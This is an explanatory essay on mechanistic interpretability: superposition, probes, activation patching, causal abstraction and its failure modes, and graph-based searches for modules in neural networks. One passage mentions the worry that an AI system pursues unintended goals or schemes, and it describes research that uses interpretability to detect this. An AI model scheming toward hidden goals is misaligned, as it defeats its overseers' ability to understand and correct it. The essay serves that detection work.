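# Modularity, search and steering as abstractions for the internal structure of neural networks

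## Neurons, directions and the three descriptions built on them

Modularity, search and steering describe what a trained neural network does inside, at a level well above the individual numbers that make it up. A network is modular if it has parts with separate jobs. It searches if it forms candidate answers or plans and compares them before one becomes the output. Something in the network steers if it determines what the network's behaviour aims at. Whether any of these descriptions fits a given network is an empirical question for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network gets from its input to its output.

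*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states the field's standard of success in practical terms. We understand a network's decision-making when we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. The field has work to do because developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases nobody understands the mechanisms it produces.

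### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. Activations vary with the input, even though the weights stay fixed after training. A layer of 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 activations for each input, which together form a vector, or a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions.

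Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so the stream after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything that the first 20 layers added.

Attention heads and MLP blocks do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions in the text by giving each earlier position a weight and bringing over a weighted mix of the information there. An MLP block is an ordinary stack of neurons that works on each position separately. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last position's vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token.

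A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step and passes a vector of activations, its hidden state, to the next step. It can therefore keep intermediate results between steps.

### Why single neurons are poor units

Much early work studied networks one neuron at a time. Researchers found the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly, looked for what those inputs had in common, and labeled the neuron accordingly. Some neurons respond to only one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. Studying larger architectural units does not help much. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads are polysemantic too and that some representations spread across several layers.

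A leading explanation is superposition. A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network that uses nearly perpendicular directions can store far more features (roughly, properties that its activations encode) than it has neurons, with some interference between them.

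Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model that shows the trade-off. It compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then reconstructs the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises the squared error Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where aᵢ is the importance of feature i. With five features and two hidden neurons, the model fits more of the features into h as they become sparser, meaning each is absent from more inputs.

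The scheme works only when features are sparse enough that they rarely occur together. Suppose the five feature directions are 72 degrees apart, each of length 1, and every bias is −0.31. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, its readout is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The readouts of its two neighbours are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0. The model therefore recovers the right feature, but at reduced strength. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, they largely cancel because their directions are 144 degrees apart, and both readouts are 0. Feature 2, which lies between them, has a readout of 0.31 even though it is absent.

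If features do not correspond to individual neurons, the natural candidate is a direction. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, such as +0.6 on one and −0.3 on another. The linear representation hypothesis is that features are directions, and that a feature's strength on a given input is how far the activation vector extends along its direction. Bereska and Gavves judge that the evidence largely supports this hypothesis in many contexts, though not everywhere. Days of the week are an exception, since some language models represent them on a circle. Intervention experiments showed that these models use the circle to do arithmetic with days. A circle needs two dimensions, so the right unit in that case is a subspace, the set of patterns that several directions span.

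As of early 2025, the most popular way to find directions that nobody has named in advance was sparse dictionary learning. Its best-known form is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that researchers train on another network's activations. The first layer expands an activation vector x into a much longer list, h = ReLU(Wx + b). The second layer rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, x′ = Σ hᵢfᵢ. The training loss penalises both rebuilding error and the total size of the hᵢ, so only a few hᵢ are above zero on any one input. Each fᵢ is called a sparse autoencoder feature, and ideally it stands for one thing that a person can name.

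Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. The pressure for sparsity can also produce odd features, such as one for "begins with e" that doesn't activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant feature activates instead. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data, which casts some doubt on the hope that the method would find the basic units of a network's computation. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one.

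Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the activations, so researchers study circuits to learn how the weights compute one feature from others. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights that connect them. One circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben sat down, and Ben gave the key to" with "Anna". In a vision network, researchers understood a curve-detecting circuit well enough to replace its parts with handmade ones. In large language models, they have mostly had such success with narrow behaviours like the sentence completion above.

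### The measuring tools

Take a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations. For instance, a researcher could collect the activations at many country names and fit a direction that separates European countries from the rest. Whether a linear probe works can depend on how the information is labeled. In a model trained on the board game Othello, researchers at first needed a nonlinear probe to recover which squares held black pieces and which held white. Bereska and Gavves recount that a linear probe sufficed once others labeled the pieces as "own" and "opponent's" instead.

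Probes show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Paul Colognese's 2023 research agenda, *High-level interpretability*, describes small probes trained to recover the location of a piece of cheese from the middle and later layers of a maze-solving network. The probes did better when the network had learned to reach the cheese than when it had learned to reach the top-right corner. But they also beat their baseline on a network with random weights, presumably because some information about the input image passes through any set of layers. As a reader of the post noted, no activation can hold more information about the cheese than the raw image does, so a probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract that information.

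**Ablation** removes a component's contribution, for example by setting one attention head's output to zero, to test whether "Paris" becomes less likely. The rest of the network may never receive that zero in normal use, so the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the head's contribution. Researchers therefore often substitute the head's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input. Later components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, which makes an important component look unimportant.

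**Activation patching** copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, a researcher can save the activations from "The capital of Italy is" and substitute one of them for the corresponding activation in a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two answers. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, the test doesn't detect information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Researchers can also patch a single subspace of an activation and leave the rest unchanged.

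The direction of copying matters too. Suppose that either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Copying one head's output from a working run into a broken run restores the answer, so that head is sufficient. Copying its output from the broken run into the working run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the answer. If the answer needs both heads, restoring one has no effect, but spoiling one breaks the answer. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss one of these two arrangements.

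Patching takes one run per component, which requires a lot of compute when there are thousands of heads and neurons or millions of autoencoder features. **Attribution patching** estimates all the effects together from gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each activation changes. If a component's activation is a in the France run and a′ in the Italy run, its estimated effect on an output score L is (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a. One might compute this for every head in the model and then patch only the twenty with the largest estimates. The formula assumes that L changes linearly between a and a′, and the estimate can be badly wrong where it doesn't.

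The **logit lens** applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. A token such as "Paris" may already have the highest score halfway through the model. The lens shows only a vector's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

### Descriptions above the level of circuits

A complete circuit diagram of a large language model would be enormous, and reading it would be a bit like learning what a chess program does from its machine instructions. Someone who knows that the program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function can immediately predict that reversing the scores would make it favor losing moves. Someone with only the instructions would have to work out that coarser description first. A coarse description is worth having if it allows such predictions, and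 causal abstraction is a formal test of whether it does.

Some questions seem to be about the whole network from the start. The post *Trying to isolate objectives* gives the example of whether a model is doing optimization at all. It contrasts low-level interpretability, which builds up from circuits, with high-level interpretability, which starts from such a question and works down. It argues for pursuing both at once.

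Modularity, search and steering answer questions of this high-level sort. Modularity concerns what the parts are, whether they are identified by their connections or by what breaks when they are removed. Search concerns how the network finds its answer. The rival account is that the network uses many heuristics, rules that map features of the input to an output without working out consequences. Steering concerns what the behaviour aims at. An answer to one question doesn't settle the others. A thermostat has a target temperature but doesn't compare plans, and a network could have clear modules without doing any search.

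"Steering" has two senses. In most interpretability papers, it means that a researcher adds a vector to a network's activations and observes how the behaviour changes. In the other sense, a system steers itself, meaning that something about it determines which outcomes its behaviour tends towards. Steven Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* applies a version of this second sense to brains. It divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, and a Steering Subsystem, which does not learn from scratch. Success at steering in the first sense is weak evidence about the second, because pushing activations along a direction can change what a network does even if that direction plays no part in setting the network's aims.

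The second sense can refer either to what a system does or to how its computation is structured. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online companion to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. They mean this as a claim about what an intelligent system does, and they compare it to the word "engine", which covers rockets, electric motors and hamster muscles even though these work very differently inside. On that usage, a network can steer without having any part that could be called its steering. *Searching for Search*, a post from work at the AI company Conjecture, instead uses "optimization" to describe the structure of the computation within a system, not just its behaviour. Researchers can use probes and patches to test only the structural claim.

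Alignment researchers worry that an AI system may pursue goals its makers did not intend. They took up these descriptions partly because the descriptions would show where to look for a network's goals. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI told the podcast AXRP (2025) that he studies how to use interpretability to detect what a network "wants" and what it might be scheming towards.

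*High-level interpretability* defines an internal objective as the criterion an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions that lead to its target outcome. Finding that mechanism leaves much less of the network to examine for the criterion. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth argues that if a network contains a general search process whose target can be changed, then with good enough tools we could point that process at a target we choose.

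Both proposals depend on structure that may not exist. Colognese had no method for locating the action-selection mechanism, even in a maze-solver, and guessed that it would be in the middle or later layers. *Trying to isolate objectives* acknowledges that a small trained agent may have no explicit objective, only a collection of heuristics that activate in different contexts. One commenter on that post thought agents were unlikely to internalise a single objective.

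## How to test whether a high-level description fits a network

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. Correct answers are not evidence for this proposal, because a network that first computed b + c would give the same answers. A researcher can distinguish the two methods only by changing an intermediate result inside the network and observing what happens. Causal abstraction makes this test formal.

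The proposal must be a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Here the rules are S = a + b and Y = S + c, where Y is the output. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, any program or algorithm can take this form. So can the network, with its activations as the variables. An alignment map specifies which part of the activations corresponds to S. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if changing S in the model and making the matching change to the network's activations always lead to the same output.

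The claim that a network searches is too vague to test in this way. It becomes a causal model once someone names the variables, such as the candidate moves and a score for each, and states how the output depends on them. The causal model might then predict that raising the score of a rejected move makes the network play it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the common language of causal abstraction to describe a wide range of interpretability methods, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors.

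### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is activation patching guided by a causal model. Suppose the network outputs 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for the source input (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, S is the sum of the first two numbers, so it is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. If we replace the base value of S with the source value and keep the third number at 3, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

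The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the network by copying the part of the activations that supposedly holds S from the source run into the base run. If the proposal is right, the output should be 12. An output of 15 would suggest that the copied part already holds the whole sum, and an output of 9 would suggest that it holds only a, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

One success proves little. With these inputs, a part of the network that held b + c would also give 12, because 1 + 11 = 12. The source (4, 5, 9) does better: swapping in its a + b still gives 12, but swapping in its b + c gives 15. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network and the causal model agree after the swap:

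IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(bᵢ, sᵢ) = M(bᵢ, sᵢ)]

N(b, s) is the network's output on base b after the swap from source s, and M(b, s) is the causal model's output after the corresponding swap. The bracket is 1 when the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. With large networks, researchers test only a sample of pairs and accept an approximate match.

A score is more or less impressive depending on which base and source inputs are paired. On a task with yes-or-no answers, guessing can get half of the pairs right. If the base and source have the same value of S, a swap passes the test even if it has no effect.

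### Distributed alignment search

The strictest versions of causal abstraction give each variable its own set of neurons. Superposition makes that unlikely, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a subspace for each variable instead.

Distributed alignment search describes the activation vector h in new coordinates, z = Rh, where R is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). The first k coordinates stand for the variable S. The researcher swaps those k coordinates between runs, converts back with h = Rᵀz, and lets the network continue. R starts out arbitrary, and the outputs are mostly wrong. Gradient descent then adjusts R, with the network's own weights frozen, to bring the outputs after each swap as close as possible to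 the causal model's. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs not used to fit R. The original method requires the researcher to choose k by hand, but a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

A layer of two neurons shows why the change of coordinates matters. Suppose the activations are h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c and h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c, and the later layers output −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + c. The base (1, 2, 3) gives activations (−0.6, 4.2), and the source (4, 5, 6) gives (0.6, 10.8). Copying the first neuron from source to base changes the output to 5.76, and copying the second changes it to 15.24. Each neuron mixes S and c, but the coordinate z₁ = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals S exactly, and z₂ = −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ equals c. Copying z₁ alone changes the activations to (3, 9) and the output to 12.

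Even with a perfect score, we can be wrong about what the subspace holds. Swapping the whole of a subspace that stores a and b side by side, without adding them, would also produce 12. Something similar happened in the original DAS experiments, where Geiger and his coauthors found perfect alignments for two variables, one recording whether two things are equal and the other whether one word entails another. The entailment subspace turned out to break down into smaller parts that recorded the identities of the words. The equality subspace did not, which is much better evidence that the network had computed equality itself.

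### What happens when the map can be anything

A rotation finds S only if the network stores it along straight directions. Some features are not stored like that, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a linear map. It is tempting, then, to allow any invertible function φ from activations to new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test then becomes empty. With no limit on φ, any algorithm counts as an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

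- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to place the algorithm's variables in their proper order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

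They show that the second assumption, though it sounds demanding, holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The last assumption restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. This restriction doesn't help much, because the test was meant to choose between such algorithms.

The proof in effect uses the map as a lookup table. Suppose a network computes b + c first. Each input produces a different activation vector, so φ can assign each vector a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. Replacing the coordinate labeled S in the code for (1, 2, 3) with the one from (4, 5, 6) gives a combination that no real input produces. The definition doesn't restrict which activation vector φ pairs with that combination, so φ can pair it with one for which the network outputs 12. There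 are always enough unused vectors, because the inputs are countable and the vectors are not. The match is therefore perfect even though the network never computes a + b.

This shows only that such a map exists, and training might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn flexible maps, using an invertible neural network as φ. In their first task, a small three-layer network receives four vectors and must decide whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄). With linear maps, the variables for the two equalities were easy to find in the early layers and much harder in the third. With the flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer indicated where the network keeps these variables. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached an IIA above 80 per cent.

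The second task was the sentence completion about Anna, Ben and the key. The causal model had a single variable, which recorded whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The flexible map reached an IIA of 100 per cent on Pythia language models (an open family for research) with random weights, even though these untrained models don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption.

The flexible maps had limits. IIA stayed at around 50 per cent for an algorithm that copies the first vector, x₁, and works out the answer from there. The map could fit this algorithm almost perfectly only when the training set was cut to 1,000 examples, which looks like memorisation.

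### Restricting the map and changing the inputs

One reply is to go back to simple maps, and the best evidence for it comes from networks whose algorithm is known in advance. Sutter and colleagues used a logical formula that can be computed in two ways. Let p, q and r be three equalities between input vectors. The first algorithm computes two values, "p and q" and "q and r", then joins them with "or". The second computes the values "q" and "p or r", then joins them with "and". They trained one network to follow each algorithm.

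At the layer where training had placed the variables, linear maps gave perfect IIA for the algorithm each network used. The wrong algorithm scored about 75 per cent on the first network and 65 per cent on the second. Flexible maps erased nearly all the difference. Linear maps could therefore distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong one in these networks, at least when training had put the variables in a convenient form.

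Linear maps also gave more plausible results during ordinary training. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to complete the sentences correctly at around step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly along with the model's ability, while the most flexible map scored close to 100 per cent throughout, even before training began. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot turn this into a formal argument for linearity. The linear map's score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Researchers who used probes had the same problem a few years earlier, and they never agreed on how to balance the risk that a complex probe memorises the answers against the risk that a simple one misses information the network uses.

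A second reply is to test on inputs that differ more from those used to fit the map. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences were different but drew on the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate names for the test, the flexible map failed on the random model. On the trained model it was still perfect, and a linear map still did reasonably well. I think this is the more convincing reply because it distinguishes a model that can do the task from one that can't, and it assumes nothing about how networks store information.

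### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a restricted map can also pass the test for the wrong reason. They invented a rule that no competent language model follows: a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. They then fitted a map to Pythia-1b, using one only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Swapping the resulting "gender" variable gave them strong control over whether the model gave "is" or "are" the higher probability.

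The trick needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. Suppose the gender coordinate is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", the number coordinate is −0.5 for both, and the verb turns plural when the number coordinate rises above zero. The two inputs differ only in gender, but copying the component along the diagonal between the two directions from "woman" to "man" raises both coordinates by 1. The number coordinate goes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the verb becomes plural. The connection between gender and number exists only in the map, not in the model itself.

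The gender rule isn't a serious proposal, but the same thing happened with a variable from a published benchmark. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so a person carries a one. Replacing that carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. The researchers found a two-dimensional subspace of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, that let them make this change. But when they removed the subspace, the model's accuracy at two-digit addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the subspace, but not proof, because later components may have compensated for the loss. Llama may still have a carry variable in some non-linear form.

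They also moved activations to points across the plane and recorded the outputs. For real subject-verb agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the gender and carry variables, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other.

### More than one explanation can pass

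Even without any such trick, several incompatible explanations can get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions and checked every candidate explanation they could enumerate. Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". The two methods need different intermediate results.

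In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, researchers found 85 circuits that could each reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), with a combined total of 159 different mappings onto the network.

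The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models, because a function of two bits has only four distinct inputs, which leaves few chances for rival explanations to disagree. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger networks may differ, but think that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear at scale should show why.

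Preferring the simplest explanation helps rule out lookup tables, provided that we count the complexity of the map between the algorithm and the network as well as that of the algorithm itself. But more than one explanation can remain. In these experiments, sparsity was not enough to choose between them, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

We may not need a unique explanation. If two descriptions both predict what the network does and let us control it, either may be good enough for the purpose. This standard is reasonable for engineering, but it weakens claims about what a network is "really" doing. Someone who wants to find a planner and replace its goal needs a description that stays correct under interventions nobody has tried yet.

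### Five working tests

High IIA is necessary for a causal model to fit, but these results show that it isn't enough. A stronger case combines five tests.

1. *Decodability.* A simple probe should recover the proposed variable from the activations, and do so better than it would from the raw input or from a network with random weights. In the addition example, it should be able to read off S. This is the weakest of the tests, because it doesn't show that the network uses S.

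2. *Causal effect.* Changing the variable should change the output in the way the description predicts. It matters that the answer becomes 12, and not just that it changes. Removing the variable should also damage the behaviour that supposedly depends on it, which is the check that the carry subspace failed. As with ablation, unnatural activations can distort the result, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) separates harmless cases of this from those that awaken otherwise inactive mechanisms.

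3. *Specificity.* Changing S should leave c alone, along with everything else that does not depend on S. If a swap produces the right sum but also ruins the network's other abilities, the researcher has probably altered more than one variable. For a supposed module, the equivalent question is whether removing it harms one kind of task and spares the rest.

4. *Prediction on unseen cases.* The description should hold for inputs and interventions that played no part in finding it. New combinations of familiar names are a weak version of this test, and new names are a stronger one.

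5. *Comparison with a simpler rival.* The rival should get the same data and the same kind of map. For addition, it might be a subspace that stores a and b separately. For a network that seems to search, it is usually a set of heuristics that pick the same moves. The most useful cases are those where the two descriptions predict different outputs, as the source (4, 5, 9) did for a + b and b + c.

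## Modules as tightly connected groups of neurons

A structural module is a group of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. The search for such modules can begin with the weights alone, whereas all five tests require running the network. Graph theory has standard methods for finding such groups. To apply them, researchers treat each neuron as a node and each connection as an edge, whose strength is the absolute value of the weight. The graph leaves out the biases, the signs of the weights and the inputs, so it can't show by itself whether a group has its own function.

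### The normalised cut

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, score a division of the network by its normalised cut, or n-cut. For each group, they divide the total weight of the edges leaving the group by the group's volume, then add up the results:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

A neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges, and a group's volume is the sum of its neurons' degrees. An edge inside the group therefore counts twice toward the volume, once for each end.

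Suppose neuron A feeds B, B feeds C, and C feeds D, with weights of 4, 1 and 4. Their degrees are 4, 5, 5 and 4. If we split the neurons into {A, B} and {C, D}, only the edge of weight 1 crosses between the groups, and each group has a volume of 9, so the n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. If we split them into {A, C} and {B, D} instead, all three edges cross, and the n-cut is 9/9 + 9/9 = 2, which is the worst possible score for two groups.

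Each term is also the long-run probability that a random walker in the group will leave it at the next step. The walker moves from neuron to neuron, choosing each edge with a probability proportional to its weight. For {A, B}, this probability is 1 in 9. In the bad split, the walker leaves every time.

A network with hundreds of neurons has too many possible splits to check them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good split but not necessarily the best one. It starts from a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹M, where M contains the edge weights and D has the degrees on its diagonal. If we give every neuron a number, multiplying by L replaces each number with its difference from the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector of L with a small eigenvalue therefore assigns similar numbers to strongly connected neurons.

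In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The next eigenvalue is 0.2, and its eigenvector gives A, B, C and D the numbers 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1, which separates A and B from C and D. To find k groups, the method takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, so each neuron gets k numbers. It then groups neurons with similar numbers using k-means, an ordinary clustering algorithm.

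The researcher has to choose k, the number of groups, and can use the eigenvalues to do so. Here they are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The largest gap is between the second and third, which suggests two groups. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses this kind of gap to count modules. Filan and colleagues fixed k at 12.

### Clusters in trained image networks

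The first version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), divided the neurons of small networks into four groups. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). After the main training, the researchers pruned each network, gradually setting 90 per cent of its weights to zero while training continued.

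Any network with a few strong weights and many zeros will have some clusters by chance, so a low n-cut alone doesn't show that training arranged the weights into groups. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered every shuffled copy. They also trained some networks with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. The table gives average n-cuts for ten networks in each condition.

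| Dataset | Dropout | N-cut of trained networks | N-cut of shuffled copies | Trained networks that beat all their shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

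The differences are fairly reliable but small. With four groups, an n-cut of 2 means that the walker has a 50 per cent chance of leaving its group at each step, averaged across the groups. Even the best average in the table corresponds to a 43 per cent chance. Networks with random initial weights scored between 2.3 and 2.45, so training and pruning lowered the n-cut, but the paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies.

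Dropout lowered the n-cut on all three datasets, so it made the groups more distinct. You might expect the opposite, because a neuron whose inputs are unreliable should spread its weights over many of them and blur the groups.

The clusters seem to come from learning something, not just from running the training algorithm. When the training set was random images with random labels, too many to memorise, the pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When the dataset was cut to 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies.

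The 2021 paper extended the method to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. It treated each channel (the output of one filter) as a node. The results depended heavily on the architecture and the training method. In small convolutional networks, pruning lowered the n-cut but did not make the networks more clusterable than their shuffled copies. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 was usually no more clusterable than its shuffled copies unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning. But six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

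A low n-cut can also be uninformative. Some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights had an n-cut close to zero because a few neurons had become almost completely disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues thought this score didn't reflect the structure of the main part of the network, so they retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

### The search in language models

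It is less clear how to draw the graph for a transformer. An attention head recomputes its connections between positions for every text, and longer texts have more connections. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 post on Meta's OPT language models, judged graph clustering unsuitable for this reason and tried two other approaches.

One approach was to look for bottlenecks. If the information passed between modules is a short summary of their results, the network should compress information into fewer dimensions in some places. The post estimated how many independent directions of change in a block's input affect its output. In the smaller model, with 125 million parameters, attention blocks showed no clear bottleneck, but MLP blocks did, with about 1,240 effective directions out of 1,536 for a two-token input. This is weak evidence for modules because an MLP block loses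 directions whenever its ReLU sets enough neurons to zero. A bottleneck in the whole model is also hard to detect because the residual stream carries the input forward past every block.

The other approach compared activations on ten texts: four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. In the later layers, activations tended to be similar across the papers, and also between two pieces of code from the Linux kernel. Activations for the news articles had little in common. In the larger model, which had 2.7 billion parameters, one of the few individual dimensions inspected clearly separated the texts.

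Any network that responds to the content of a text would produce some of this similarity, with or without modules. The post's much better test was to remove everything except the part responsible for writing code, so that the model would produce code when given a passage of Shakespeare. The post reports finding no such part and no strong evidence for or against modularity.

### Why training might produce modules

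The best-known explanation for modularity comes from simulated evolution. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved networks under goals that changed repeatedly but always combined the same subgoals. One task used a "retina" of eight pixels, and the goal alternated between detecting whether both the left and right sides contained a pattern and detecting whether at least one did. When the goal switches, a network with separate left and right detectors has to change only the small part that combines their outputs, while a network without this separation may need changes almost everywhere.

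In the version with logic circuits, according to the post *Evolution of Modularity*, the circuits became modular when the goal changed every 20 generations but not when it stayed the same. Kashtan later wrote that constant goals typically led to highly optimal systems without modular structure. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) notes that goals with shared sub-problems can also make evolution much faster.

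The effect may be fragile. Across many settings, a later attempt to reproduce the retina experiment produced non-modular networks even when the goals changed, possibly because repeatedly switching between the same two goals rewards any network that handles that switch well, modular or not. Goals that keep changing in new ways would be a fairer test.

Another explanation is that modules arise because selection penalizes connections, and that the ability to adapt quickly to new goals is a useful side effect. In 2013, Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved networks on almost the same task with a constant goal, but penalized connections. The networks became modular, and when the goal switched once, they adapted faster than networks evolved without the penalty.

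Plain gradient descent has neither pressure in an obvious form. The loss function stays the same throughout training, and training keeps a connection between two groups if it reduces the loss even slightly. The common penalty on squared weights doesn't help much, because it favours many small weights over a few large ones. For example, two weights of 1 add 2 to the penalty, while a single weight of 2 adds 4. Pruning does act as a pressure against connections, which is why Filan and colleagues used it. The many kinds of text in a language model's training data may act like changing goals with shared sub-problems, but the evolution experiments don't show whether they do.

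Filan and colleagues also tested whether a task with separable parts would produce clusters. They put two digits side by side in one image and asked for the last digit of their sum, so that a network could process the halves separately and then combine the answers. For comparison, they trained other networks on images with the same digit on both sides and asked for that digit. Networks trained on the sums were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were no lower than those of the comparison networks. The separable task therefore had at most a modest effect on clustering.

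### Training with a clusterability loss

If modules don't appear by themselves, researchers can reward them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k clusters before training. They then measure the share of squared weight that stays within clusters:

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² within clusters) / (sum of all Wᵢⱼ²)

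In the four-neuron example, the split {A, B}, {C, D} gives C = (16 + 16) / (16 + 1 + 16) = 0.97. With k equal clusters and evenly spread weights, C is 1/k. Training minimises the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets how strongly training favours separation. The initial division into clusters can be arbitrary, because training shapes the weights to fit it.

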